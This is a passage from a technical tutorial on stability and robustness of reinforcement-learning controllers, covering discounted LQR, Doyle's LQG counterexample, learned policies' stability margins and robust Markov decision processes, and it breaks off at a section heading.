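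When the plant is unstable without control, even knowing the policy's exact gain is not enough, because a policy that does nothing has a gain of zero and the balancing robot falls over. A proof has to show that the policy corrects enough but not too much. For this robot with exact motors, a continuous policy works if its correction always opposes the tilt and is between 0.2 and 2.2 times as large, with a margin at both ends. Jin and Lavaei's proof requires the linear part of the plant to be stable without control, so the engineer would first have to add a simple stabilising controller.

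### A finite return does not imply stability

Even a perfectly trained policy can be unstable, because a high discounted return and a stable loop are different goals. Take the robot with exact motors, $x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t$, and let each step cost $x_t^2 + 100\,u_t^2$, so that tilting is cheap and using the motors is expensive. The learner minimises the sum of these costs, each multiplied by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma = 0.6$. De Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues (2025), in *Discounted LQR*, give the equations for any linear plant. For this one, the lowest achievable cost from a tilt of $x$ is $P x^2$ and the optimal policy is $u = -kx$, where

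$$P = 1 + \frac{144\,\gamma P}{100 + \gamma P} , \qquad k = \frac{1.2\,\gamma P}{100 + \gamma P} .$$

The solution is $P \approx 6.02$ and $k \approx 0.042$. The tilt then grows by a factor of about 1.16 at every step, and the robot falls over. This policy is the true optimum, so the fall is not a training error. From a tilt of one degree, its cost is 6.02, compared with 7.35 for doing nothing and more than 12.5 for any linear policy that keeps the robot upright.

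Discounting by $\gamma$ has the same effect on the total cost as shrinking the state and the action by $\sqrt{\gamma}$ at every step. With $\gamma = 0.6$, the robot's growth factor of 1.2 becomes $1.2 \times \sqrt{0.6} \approx 0.93$, so the discounted problem is identical to an undiscounted one for a robot that rights itself. De Brusse and colleagues show that, in general, the optimal policy stabilises this shrunken plant but may not stabilise the real one. For the balancing robot, it stabilises the real plant only when $\gamma$ is above 0.8. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the optimal $k$ is 0.376, the gentler controller from the data example, and the tilt shrinks by a factor of 0.82 per step.

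Raising the discount can also make a plant unstable and then stable again. De Brusse and colleagues give an example with two states in which the plant is stable without control. The policy that is optimal for the stated cost keeps the plant stable for discounts below 0.02, makes it unstable between 0.02 and 0.12, and keeps it stable above 0.12.

Discounts in practice are often much closer to 1. At 0.99, a linear policy, including one that does nothing, has a finite quadratic cost only if the state grows by less than a factor of about 1.005 per step. A finite cost therefore rules out a quick fall but still allows a slow one. If a robot acts 50 times a second and its tilt grows by just under a factor of 1.005 per step, the tilt doubles in about three seconds.

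Capping the cost also removes the protection. Suppose the designer caps the cost of tilting at 1 per step and keeps $\gamma = 0.99$. From a tilt of 2 degrees, doing nothing has a total discounted cost of exactly 100, however far the robot falls. Any policy that keeps the tilt bounded has a discounted motor cost of at least 172, so the optimal policy lets the robot fall.

Some guarantees still hold when the discount is close to 1. *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues, 2017) proves a form of stability for general nonlinear plants, assuming that the controller can steer the plant and that the cost reveals its state. As the discount approaches 1, the result covers a larger region of starting states, and the state ends up in a smaller neighbourhood. The conclusion is weaker with random disturbances. *Robust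 Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (2025) shows that, for discounts close enough to 1, the state keeps returning near a certain set with high probability until a failure occurs, and that the expected time to failure is long.

Checking stability from the learned values alone can require a discount factor much closer to 1 than stability itself requires. A common test requires $P$ to be less than $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the cost weight on the state. The balancing robot passes this test only from about $\gamma = 0.98$, although the optimal policy stabilises it from 0.8. A newer test by de Brusse and colleagues works for the robot as soon as $\gamma$ exceeds 0.8. In their two-state example, it works only from 0.30, while the true stability limit is 0.12.

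Methods that learn a value function can still produce an unstable loop when the discount is removed. They look for a function that satisfies the Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the value of the next. *Is Bellman Equation Enough for Learning Control?* (2025) proves, for linear plants in continuous time, that at most one solution leads to a stable loop. Without discounting, the balancing robot's equation has two solutions, $P \approx 47.1$ and $P \approx -2.1$. The first gives a stable loop, but the policy from the second makes the tilt grow by a factor of 1.23 per step. Here we can discard the second solution because a cost cannot be negative, but a learner that checks only whether the equation holds would accept either.

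Better optimisation can't remove the mismatch between return and stability if the objective is fixed, but the designer can change the objective or add stability as a constraint. De Brusse and colleagues add the constraint and compute a stabilising policy close to the unstable optimum. Their calculation uses the plant's equations, so a learner that has only a simulator can't use it.

### States that training never visits

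A linear policy with one state is fully determined by its action at a single non-zero tilt, but a network can behave differently in every region. Suppose training episodes start at a tilt of 2 degrees and last 100 steps, and the network has learned $u = -x$. The tilts are then 2, 0.4, 0.08 and so on, so 98 of the 100 visited states lie within a tenth of a degree of upright. Now suppose a second network matches the first up to 2 degrees on either side, but its correction stays at 2 for larger tilts. Both networks get the same return in training. At 9 degrees the second still recovers, slowly. At 11 degrees its correction is too small, and the next tilt is 11.2. The first network, if it continues as $u = -x$, recovers from both.

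Evidence from actual training is consistent with this but less specific. Donti and colleagues tested policies on several simple tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and flying a quadrotor, and found that pure reinforcement learning often produced policies that were unstable under disturbances, both during and after training. Their comparison does not separate poor coverage from the other causes. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2023), in *Rational Neural Network Controllers*, note that an engineer can analyse a trained network and derive a guarantee for a stated region, but that the guarantee may be poor. For networks trained to imitate an existing controller, they say this is because training optimises nothing related to the guarantee.

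In unvisited states, the plant's behaviour is harder to predict than the policy's. After training, the engineer has every weight of the network and can compute its action at any tilt, so checking the policy is limited only by algorithms and computing time. But the engineer knows the real plant only from past runs, so any claim about its behaviour in an untested state depends on an assumption, such as linearity or a limit on how fast its behaviour changes from state to state.

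## High reward with almost no stability margin: Doyle's example repeated with reinforcement learning

A learned policy can be fragile even when the learner has unlimited data, the objective has no discount, and the policy is linear. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained such a policy on a plant with two states. Its cost was 8.3% above the lowest possible, but motors just over 1% stronger than in training would have made the loop unstable. Control engineers had known since 1978 that the optimal controller for this plant is even more fragile.

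### Guaranteed margins when the policy sees the full state

The linear quadratic regulator uses exact measurements of every state variable and applies the optimal control $u = -Kx$, where $K$ is a fixed matrix. In continuous time, it has large stability margins for any plant. The loop stays stable if the gain of any input channel rises without limit or falls by half, and its phase margin is at least 60 degrees (Postlethwaite, 2000).

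For a plant with one input, these figures follow from an inequality. With the regulator in place, $|1 + L(i\omega)| \ge 1$ at every frequency, where $L$ is the open-loop response. So $S = 1/(1+L)$ has magnitude at most 1, and the disk margin formula with $\sigma = 1$ gives a margin of at least 1. The disk $f = 1/(1-\delta)$ with $|\delta| < 1$ contains every complex number whose real part is above one half. It therefore includes every real gain above 0.5 and every phase shift $\theta$ smaller than 60 degrees, since a phase shift of $\theta$ has real part $\cos\theta$.

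The guarantee requires a linear plant, exact readings of the whole state and a controller that acts continuously. Controllers that act in steps approach the guaranteed margins as they sample faster. The balancing robot acts in steps, so its margins are smaller. If the controller minimizes the sum of $x_t^2 + 100\,u_t^2$ with no discount, the optimal $k$ is 0.384, and the robot stays up if its motors deliver between 0.52 and 5.7 times the command. If motor effort is barely penalized, the optimal $k$ approaches 1.2 and the range shrinks to between 0.17 and 1.83, though both ranges are still comfortable.

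### Doyle's counterexample

The linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controller is the optimal controller for a linear plant with Gaussian noise and a quadratic cost when the sensors are noisy and measure only some of the state variables. It uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state. At each step, the filter predicts the next state from the model and the last command, then corrects the prediction in proportion to its mismatch with the new measurement. The controller then multiplies the estimate by the regulator's $K$ as if it were the true state.

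Engineers wanted to know whether the regulator's margins survive the addition of the filter. Doyle (1978), in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators*, answered in an abstract of three words: "There are none." His plant is

$$\dot x_1 = x_1 + x_2 + w, \qquad \dot x_2 = x_2 + u + w, \qquad y = x_1 + v ,$$

where $w$ is a random disturbance of intensity $W$, called process noise, and $v$ is sensor noise of intensity 1. The cost is the long-run average of $q\,(x_1+x_2)^2 + u^2$. The optimal controller multiplies both estimated states by $f = 2 + \sqrt{4+q}$, and its filter corrects both estimates by $d = 2 + \sqrt{4+W}$ times the mismatch. If the motors deliver $m$ times the command, the loop can be stable only when

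$$1 - \frac{d+f-4}{2df} \;<\; m \;<\; 1 + \frac{1}{df} .$$

With $q = W = 1{,}000$, both $f$ and $d$ are about 33.7, and the upper limit is 1.0009. Doyle could bring the limit as close to 1 as he liked by making $q$ and $W$ larger. Making them smaller does not help much, because $f$ and $d$ only fall to 4 as $q$ and $W$ approach zero, and the loop still becomes unstable if the motors are more than 6.25% too strong.

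The trouble comes from a prediction error that is multiplied by both gains, which is why the product $df$ appears. The filter predicts the state from the command, assuming the motors deliver exactly that command. If they deliver slightly more, the prediction is wrong by an amount proportional to the command. The filter multiplies the resulting mismatch by $d$ and the controller multiplies the estimate by $f$, so the error enters the next command. A regulator that measures the full state makes no prediction, so it doesn't have this feedback path.

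### The same plant with reinforcement learning

The LQG problem is also a partially observable decision process whose reward is minus the cost. A reinforcement learner that maximises this reward is therefore looking for Doyle's fragile controller. Venkataraman and Seiler tested what it finds in practice. They converted the plant to time steps of 0.1 seconds:

$$x_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.1052 & 0.1105 \\ 0 & 1.1052 \end{pmatrix} x_t + \begin{pmatrix} 0.0053 \\ 0.1052 \end{pmatrix} u_t + \begin{pmatrix} 0.1105 \\ 0.1052 \end{pmatrix} w_t , \qquad y_t = x_{1,t} + v_t .$$

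The process noise has variance 1,000, the sensor noise has variance 1, and $q$ is 1,000.

Since the policy sees only $y_t$, it needs a memory, here a vector $z_t$ of two numbers:

$$z_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & \theta_1 \\ 1 & \theta_2 \end{pmatrix} z_t + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} y_t , \qquad u_t = \begin{pmatrix} \theta_3 & \theta_4 \end{pmatrix} z_t .$$

Training adjusts the four parameters $\theta_1$ to $\theta_4$. The policy contains no copy of the plant's equations, but it can express the optimal LQG controller, so the search could in principle have found it. The algorithm drew 30,000 random starting points from a box, took 100 gradient steps from each and kept the best result.

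Venkataraman and Seiler computed the reward and its gradient exactly instead of estimating them from simulated runs. For a linear loop driven by random noise, the long-run covariance of the state solves the Lyapunov equation, a linear matrix equation, and the average reward can be calculated from that covariance. Sampled estimates would converge to the same values as the number of runs grew. A shortage of data therefore cannot be the cause of the fragility, though the experiment does not measure how much data a learner needs.

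| | Optimal LQG controller | Best learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | 137,300 | 148,800 |
| Plant gains with a stable loop | 0.9802 to 1.0007 | 0.9633 to 1.0109 |
| Phase margin | 0.070 degrees | 0.331 degrees |
| Disk margin $m_d$ | 1.0007 | 1.009 |

Their disk margin $m_d$ describes a disk of gains and phase shifts that runs from $1/m_d$ to $m_d$ along the real axis, so a value of 1 means no margin.

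The learned policy tolerates about fifteen times as much excess gain as the optimal one, but only because the search stopped before reaching the optimum. A longer search would converge on the LQG controller, and the tolerance would shrink towards 0.07%. The search method made little difference. In an earlier version of the paper, Venkataraman and Seiler drew 100,000 policies at random and kept the best, without gradient steps. That policy's LQG objective was 8% above the minimum, and it tolerated gains from 0.9626 to 1.0059.

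Venkataraman and Seiler point out that training on real hardware would not help, because the machine's dynamics may drift, and a manufacturer may train a policy on one robot and then install it on many others that differ slightly.

### External noise and model error

Training with stronger process noise, which is meant to help a policy cope with a changed plant, makes the margin smaller on Doyle's plant. In Doyle's formula, raising $W$ from 1,000 to 100,000 increases $d$ from 34 to 318 and cuts the tolerated excess gain from at most 0.09% to at most 0.009%.

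Process noise $w$ disturbs the plant by an amount that does not depend on the command. Stronger noise makes the filter's predictions less reliable, so the optimal filter corrects its estimate more sharply after each measurement, and the commands respond more sharply too. A motor error, by contrast, is proportional to the command and feeds back through the loop with it. Sharper corrections amplify this error, but training with $w$ alone never produces it, so the reward does not discourage sharper corrections.

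The effect of noise on the margin also depends on where the noise enters. In Doyle's example, $w$ pushes both states equally, and more noise shrinks the margin. If the noise instead enters only through $x_2$, where the motors act, raising $W$ from 1 to a million with $q = 1$ widens the tolerated gains from 0.91–1.08 to 0.52–6.05, most of what the full-state regulator would offer. Doyle ended his note by suggesting that engineers design the filter for fictitious noise, an idea they later developed into a method called loop transfer recovery.

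Venkataraman and Seiler's remedy is to include model error in training. They multiply the command by $1 + \delta$, with $\delta$ drawn uniformly between $-b$ and $b$ for each round of data collection, and maximise the average reward over these draws and the noise. A policy that loses stability within this range receives an extremely low reward on some draws, so the search moves away from it. If there are several inputs, each gets its own random factor. The method is a narrow form of domain randomisation, in which a simulator draws its physical parameters at random, and it requires no equations for the plant.

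They trained on Doyle's plant with $b$ at 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, repeating each setting 20 times. Increasing $b$ raised the disk margin but lowered the reward on the unperturbed plant, so an engineer can use $b$ to trade reward for margin.

The balancing robot shows how much performance is lost by allowing for random motor strength. Suppose the only penalty is on squared tilt, with none on motor effort. Then $k = 1.2$ is optimal however strong the random pushes from outside are. If the motors' strength instead varies at random from step to step with a standard deviation of 50%, the expected squared tilt after one step is $\left((1.2-k)^2 + 0.25\,k^2\right)x^2$, which is smallest at $k = 0.96$. The range of constant motor gains that keep the robot upright moves from 0.17–1.83 to 0.21–2.29, gaining much more at the top than it loses at the bottom. With exact motors, the new policy leaves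 24% of the tilt after each step where the old one left none, and its average squared tilt under random pushes is 6% higher.

Control theorists call this kind of randomness multiplicative noise, and they have proved some results about it. *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise* (2020) points out that the optimal gain depends on model uncertainty when the noise is multiplicative but not when it is added from outside. A one-line result in *Learning robust control for LQR systems with multiplicative noise via policy gradient* (2019) connects random errors with constant ones. If $x_{t+1} = (a + \delta_t)\,x_t$ is stable on average (its mean square goes to zero) when $\delta_t$ has variance $\alpha$, then $x_{t+1} = (a + \phi)\,x_t$ is stable for every constant error

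$$|\phi| \le \sqrt{a^2 + \alpha} - |a| .$$

For the robot with $k = 0.96$, this guarantees stability with motors up to 31% too weak or too strong. The true limits are 79% too weak and 129% too strong, so the proven margin is conservative. *Robust Control Design for Linear Systems via Multiplicative Noise* (2020) proves margins for linear systems with more states. These margins also grow with the variance of the noise and vanish without noise.

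None of this proves that scaled inputs work on Doyle's plant. The two results on the regulator assume that the policy receives the full state and that the random errors change at every step instead of once per round of data collection. Venkataraman and Seiler left the theory of their method to future work.

They also considered changing the reward. The stability margin on Doyle's plant shrinks as the penalty on the state grows, so the designer would have to accept worse control of disturbances to widen it. By Doyle's formula, changing the reward weights alone could never raise the tolerated excess gain above 6.25%.

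### A flexible aircraft

Doyle's plant is unstable without control, and the four-parameter policy can reproduce its optimal controller exactly. Either feature might have explained the result, so Venkataraman and Seiler tried a second plant, a simplified flexible aircraft with a slow rigid motion at 1 radian per second and a lightly damped bending motion at 10. The optimal LQG controller for this plant has a cost of 0.0072 and a disk margin of 1.0091. That controller needs a memory of four numbers, but the learned policy had a memory of only three and six adjustable parameters, so the search could not reach the optimum.

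They ran the search 25 times, each with 10,000 random starts and 1,000 gradient steps. The costs ranged from 0.0075 to 0.0085, and the disk margins from 1.0131 to 1.31. Some of these policies would fail if the plant's gain rose by a few per cent, while others would tolerate a rise of 31%, although all of them had been trained on the same reward. An engineer could therefore learn little about a policy's margin from its reward. Scaling the inputs at random during training again raised both the margins and the cost.

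Venkataraman and Seiler chose the box of starting values for the search by trial and error, so that most policies in it were themselves stable systems. They note that in practice an engineer would need some prior knowledge of the plant to do this.

### Measured margins of deep policies

These experiments prove that a policy can earn near-optimal reward with almost no stability margin. They cannot show how often this happens, because both plants are small and linear and were already known to be fragile. Finding out would require measuring the margins of many neural network policies, and very few researchers have published such measurements.

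Stability margins can be estimated without a plant model. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes how to estimate gain and delay margins experimentally by recording whether the controller succeeds or fails. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) recommends adding delay at the plant's input until the system becomes unstable, and suggests that a controller should tolerate a delay of around 10% of its rise time.

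Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025) make the most direct comparison in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*. They trained four deep reinforcement learning algorithms (DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2) on the same quadratic cost as a linear quadratic regulator with integral action, which removes steady errors. On two masses joined by a spring, a standard test problem, the regulator had a gain margin of 21 decibels, meaning the gain could increase elevenfold before the system became unstable. The learned policies had margins of 1.43 to 2.85 decibels and tolerated increases of only 18% to 39%. On a linear model of a chemical reactor, the regulator had a margin of 40 decibels and the learned policies had margins of 1.83 to 2.51 decibels.

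These margins are much larger than those on Doyle's plant, but the cause may be different. In Doyle's example the optimal controller itself is fragile, and falling short of the optimum slightly improved robustness. Here the regulator designed for the stated cost has a large gain margin, which the learned policies failed to match. The regulator also tolerated more delay than any learned policy on the reactor, but on the two masses it tolerated only an extra 0.17 seconds, while the learned policies tolerated 0.25 to 0.52 seconds.

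The regulator also had a larger gain margin on a nonlinear model of an underwater vehicle, at 25 decibels against 13 to 16 for the learned policies. But when Agyei and colleagues combined rudder limits, unmodelled dynamics, a disturbance and sensor noise, the regulator's oscillations grew without bound, while all four learned policies kept control. They attribute the failure to windup, in which the integral term keeps growing while the rudder is at its limit. A gain margin does not account for such limits, and for a neural network it describes only a linear approximation or signals of a particular size.

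Two other recent papers give partial evidence. *React to Surprises* (2025) varies the mass in a linear cart-pole problem and reports the effect on cost instead of a margin. Recurrent networks with no built-in guarantee did not reliably learn to stabilise this plant, but those that did reached about the same cost as policies that were stable by design. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) reports a robustness figure of 0.7917 for its benchmark. It does not treat this figure as a certified margin for the trained DDPG policy, because the underlying theory requires a verified margin for a specific linear controller.

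Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, proved that a neural network controller stabilizes a pendulum for every input gain from 0.75 to 1.25, within a bounded region of angles and speeds. They built on a 2025 conference paper by Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler about the stability margins of such controllers. But their method starts from a controller designed with the pendulum's equations and uses those equations throughout, whereas a policy trained only on rewards has no access to them.

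## Robustness to wrong transition probabilities: the robust Markov decision process

Venkataraman and Seiler made a policy more tolerant by training it on the average over a range of motor strengths. A robust Markov decision process uses the worst case instead of the average. The designer specifies a set of possible transition probabilities and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. This definition of robustness is the closest in reinforcement learning to the uncertainty set of robust control.

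Iyengar, in *Robust dynamic programming* (2002; journal version 2005), and Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005), worked out the basic theory at about the same time.

### The worst case as an objective

Write $\mathcal P$ for the set of transition probabilities that the designer considers possible. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{P \in \mathcal P}\; \mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] .$$

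Both papers reduce it to an equation for $V(s)$, the highest return that a policy can guarantee from state $s$:

$$V(s) = \max_a\;\min_{p \in \mathcal P(s,a)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s') \Big] .$$

Here $\mathcal P(s,a)$ is the set of possible distributions over the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. Without the minimum, this is the ordinary Bellman equation.

For example, a delivery robot might discount future rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. At each step it either survives or breaks down, and after a breakdown it receives no more reward. Action A, driving fast, gives a reward of 10 per step, and action B, driving carefully, gives 8. If the robot always takes an action that gives reward $r$ and survives each step with probability $p$, its expected return is $r/(1 - 0.9p)$.

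| | Nominal survival | Nominal value | Worst survival | Worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (pays 10) | 0.90 | 52.6 | 0.70 | 27.0 |
| B (pays 8) | 0.92 | 46.5 | 0.90 | 42.1 |

The ordinary solution is A and the robust solution is B. The robot earns 12% less with B than with A if the nominal model is right, and 56% more if the worst case is true.

Iyengar measured the same trade-off on randomly generated stopping problems, in which the only decision is when to stop. With uncertainty sets at 95% confidence, the robust policy's value was about 15% lower than the ordinary policy's under the nominal model, but more than 2.5 times as high in the worst case. Iyengar called the experiments preliminary and suggested that the two policies differed in only a few critical states.

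### Why value iteration still converges

Value iteration starts from any guess for $V$, puts it into the right-hand side of the equation, and repeats with the result. Each pass shrinks the error to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, both in an ordinary decision process and in one with an adversary.

Suppose two guesses differ by at most $\delta$ in every state. For a fixed action and a fixed $p$, the right-hand sides differ by at most $\gamma\delta$, because the guesses enter only as averages multiplied by $\gamma$. Taking the minimum over $p$ preserves this bound, because if every number in one list is within $\gamma\delta$ of its counterpart in another, the smallest numbers in the two lists are also within $\gamma\delta$ of each other. The same is true of the largest numbers, so taking the maximum over actions also preserves the bound. If one of the guesses is the true solution,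 the other therefore moves closer to it with every pass.

For the delivery robot, starting from zero, the passes give values of 10, 16.3, 21.2, 25.2 and so on, approaching 42.1. The best action is A in the first two passes and B in the later ones. With only one or two steps left, the robot has little future reward to lose, so A is better even in the worst case.

The extra computation comes from the inner minimum. On random problems with 500 states and 10 actions, Iyengar's robust version needed about 150 passes, as many as the ordinary one, but took roughly twice as long. With 2,000 states it took nearly five times as long. Nilim and El Ghaoui showed in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that for suitable sets of transition probabilities, the extra computation grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. For other sets, each pass can take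 too much computation to be practical, as *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023) points out.

### Rectangularity

The robust Bellman equation lets the adversary choose $p$ separately for every state and action. Researchers call a set (s,a)-rectangular if it allows every combination of these choices. The name refers to a rectangle, in which any permitted $x$ can go with any permitted $y$.

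Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studied a weaker condition, s-rectangularity, in which the adversary still chooses probabilities independently at each state, but its choices for different actions within a state may be linked. Randomising between actions can then be worthwhile. Suppose the delivery robot's two risks have a common cause, so that B's survival probability is 0.92 when A's is at its worst, 0.7, and 0.9 when A's is at its best, also 0.9. If the robot picks A with probability 1/11 at every step, its overall chance of survival is 0.9 in either case. Its guaranteed return rises from 42.1 to 43.1 because it sometimes collects A's higher reward.

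Rectangularity makes the problem tractable because it lets the adversary choose the transition probabilities in one state without restricting its choice in another. An ordinary policy has the same freedom when it chooses actions, and dynamic programming depends on it. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026), an introduction to the field, shows that once the policy is fixed, the adversary faces an ordinary decision process, with transition probabilities as its actions and the negative of the policy's reward as its own.

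If the set is not rectangular, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard. Grand-Clément proves this using the problem of finding a round trip that visits every town on a map exactly once. The states are $n$ towns, and the policy has no choices to make. The reward is 1 in the starting town and 0 elsewhere, so the adversary tries to keep the traveller away from the start as long as possible. The adversary may use only existing roads, and the probabilities of arriving at each town, summed over all the towns of departure, must equal one. Under this condition, the average time to get back to the start is at most $n$ steps. The total discounted reward can fall to its lower limit of $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ only if some route passes through all $n$ towns before coming back. An algorithm that computed the worst case would therefore also decide whether such a round trip exists, which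 is NP-hard. The problem is hard even though the set is convex, because the condition on arrivals links the adversary's choices at different towns.

Grand-Clément shows that without rectangularity, the best policy may also need to remember the past and may depend on how likely each starting state is. We can still write down the robust Bellman equation state by state, and value iteration still converges, but the limit may be lower than the true worst-case return. Two sources that appear to disagree about this equation are therefore each right in their own sense. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) states that contracting Bellman operators do not exist for non-rectangular sets, whereas Grand-Clément proves the contraction for any compact set.

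### A fixed mass treated as a changing one

The uncertainty in a real machine is often a single unknown number, such as its mass, which affects the transition probabilities in every state at once. The resulting set of possible transition probabilities is usually not rectangular. To use the robust Bellman equation, the designer has to enlarge this set to the smallest rectangular set that contains it, which can change the decision.

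Suppose a robot carries a load that is either heavy or light. Its route alternates between a steep slope and a windy ridge, starting on the slope, and it earns 10 per step. On the slope, it survives a step with probability 0.75 if the load is heavy and 0.95 if it is light. On the ridge, these probabilities are reversed. With a discount factor of 0.9, the route is worth 39.6 with a heavy load and 43.9 with a light one. In the rectangular set, however, the adversary can make the load heavy on every slope and light on every ridge. The robot then survives each step with probability 0.75, and the route is worth only 30.8. If the robot could instead take a safe job worth 35, the robust policy would choose it, even though the route is worth more with either load.

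In this example, the adversary's load changes at every step. Grand-Clément proves more generally that if the adversary may choose new transition probabilities at each step, knowing the current state, then a policy that depends only on the current state has the same worst case as it does over the rectangular extension of the set. Making the set rectangular therefore has the same effect on such a policy's worst case as letting the plant vary over time.

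Iyengar showed that, against a policy that depends only on the current state, an adversary that must permanently fix its choice for each state and action can do as much harm as one that may change it at every visit. So the designer loses nothing by allowing variation over time, provided that the fixed adversary could already choose separately for each state and action. The robot's load does not meet this condition, because the same load determines survival on both the slope and the ridge.

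Allowing variation over time also removes the benefit of learning about the plant. Grand-Clément's example amounts to a robot that chooses between two grips at every second step. The right grip gives a reward of 1 on the following step, and the wrong one gives nothing. Suppose first that the same grip is always right, but the designer does not know which. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy without memory chooses between the grips with equal probability each time and guarantees an expected return of 2.37. A policy with memory chooses at random only once, sees whether the grip was rewarded, and uses the right grip from then on, which guarantees 4.29. If the right grip may change at every visit, memory does not help, and the best guarantee is again 2.37.

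Nilim and El Ghaoui describe replacing a fixed uncertainty with a time-varying one as "common in robust control". But structured singular value analysis uses information about where errors enter, whereas assuming rectangularity discards such information so that the problem can be solved.

Whether the enlarged set is reasonable depends on the plant. Iyengar compares two kinds of network with uncertain delays. Rectangularity is plausible for road traffic, because the delays may well have changed by the time a driver returns to the same junction. It may not be plausible for a data network, because packets return much sooner than conditions change. Grand-Clément and Si (2024), in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, investigated which sets dynamic programming can handle, and Grand-Clément concludes that rectangularity is in some sense the weakest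 assumption under which dynamic programming works.

### The common uncertainty sets

Most uncertainty sets consist of all distributions within some distance of an estimate $\hat p$, with a separate radius for each state or each state-action pair.

- With total variation, the adversary may move a fixed amount of probability, $\sigma$, from the best outcomes to the worst. The delivery robot's sets are of this kind, with $\sigma = 0.2$ for A and $0.02$ for B.
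- With the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the set contains every $p$ with $D(p\,\|\,\hat p) \le \rho$. It contains no distribution that gives a positive probability to an outcome with an estimated probability of zero. If the robot never broke down in testing and $\hat p$ is the observed frequency, a breakdown is impossible everywhere in the set, however large $\rho$ is.
- The chi-square divergence adds up the squared differences in probability, each divided by the estimated probability. It has the same blind spot.
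- A finite list of $K$ scenarios for each state and action multiplies the cost of each pass by about $K$.

For the Kullback-Leibler set, the inner minimum looks like a problem with one unknown per possible next state, but duality reduces it to a search over one number $\eta$:

$$\min_{D(p\|\hat p) \le \rho} \sum_{s'} p(s')V(s') = \max_{\eta \ge 0}\Big\{ -\eta\rho - \eta \log \sum_{s'} \hat p(s')\, e^{-V(s')/\eta} \Big\} .$$

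The designer can set the radius from data. Iyengar uses a standard statistical approximation that, for a process with two outcomes and $n$ trials, gives a 95% confidence set with $\rho \approx 1.92/n$. Suppose the delivery robot survived 90% of its trials with action A. After 10 trials, the lowest survival probability in the set is about 0.67, though the approximation is rough for so few trials. After 100 trials it is 0.84, and after 1,000 it is 0.88. The guaranteed value of A rises from 25 to 40 and then to 48, so with enough data A becomes the robust choice again. Iyengar advises against sets based on other norms that are popular in modelling, because they have no statistical basis and the designer has no good way to choose their size.

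When each state and action has its own 95% confidence set, the chance that all the sets contain their true distributions can be far below 95%. With 100 independent estimates, it is under 1%. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem therefore build a single confidence region that contains all the unknown parameters with a chosen probability. The policy then achieves at least its computed worst-case return with at least that probability.

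### How much data robust learning needs

If the designer has a simulator of the nominal plant, a learner can sample transitions from it, estimate $\hat p$ and solve the robust problem around the estimate. Theorists ask how many samples the learner needs to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best guaranteed return. For an ordinary decision process with $S$ states, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, the answer is of the order of

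$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2} ,$$

apart from logarithmic factors. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this is about a million samples for each state and action.

According to the survey *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025), learning in the robust problem with total variation sets is at least as easy as in the ordinary problem, even though the learner has to prepare for plants it never samples. One reason is that the adversary brings the values of the states closer together. If it can always send the plant to the worst state with probability $\sigma$, the values of the best and worst states differ by at most $1/(1 - \gamma(1-\sigma))$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\sigma = 0.2$ this bound is 4.8, whereas without an adversary the difference can approach 100. An average of numbers with a smaller range takes fewer samples to estimate.

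Other sets may need more samples. *ORVIT* (2025) cites a near-optimal bound for chi-square sets that grows with $(1+\sigma)/(1-\gamma)^4$, which at $\gamma = 0.99$ is at least 100 times the figure for the ordinary problem. For Kullback-Leibler sets and a fixed batch of data, it quotes a bound with a factor of $e^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps. For 100 steps this factor is about $10^{43}$. The bound also has $\sigma^2$ in the denominator, so it becomes infinite as the set shrinks to a single model. It must be far too high for small sets, because the problem becomes the ordinary one in that limit. Work on these bounds continues, for example in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026).

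Two recent papers replace the discounted return with the long-run average reward. *Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes $n$ samples for each state and action and solves a discounted robust problem with discount factor $\gamma = 1 - 1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.99 when $n = 10{,}000$. It proves that the resulting policy is close to the best for a finite $n$. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) finds the optimal rate for (s,a)-rectangular total variation sets. It leaves open what happens when the set links different states or when the learner must explore without a simulator.

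ORVIT works without a simulator that can start from any state, and its reported bounds are comparable to those for learning with one. But all of these figures count the samples from the nominal plant that a learner needs to find the robust policy for a given set. They do not show whether the real plant is in that set. Bounds that grow with $S$ are also of little use for a robot with a dozen state variables, since even a coarse grid has too many states. For such problems, deep-learning methods approximate the adversary instead of computing the exact minimum.

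### Regularisers that act as uncertainty sets

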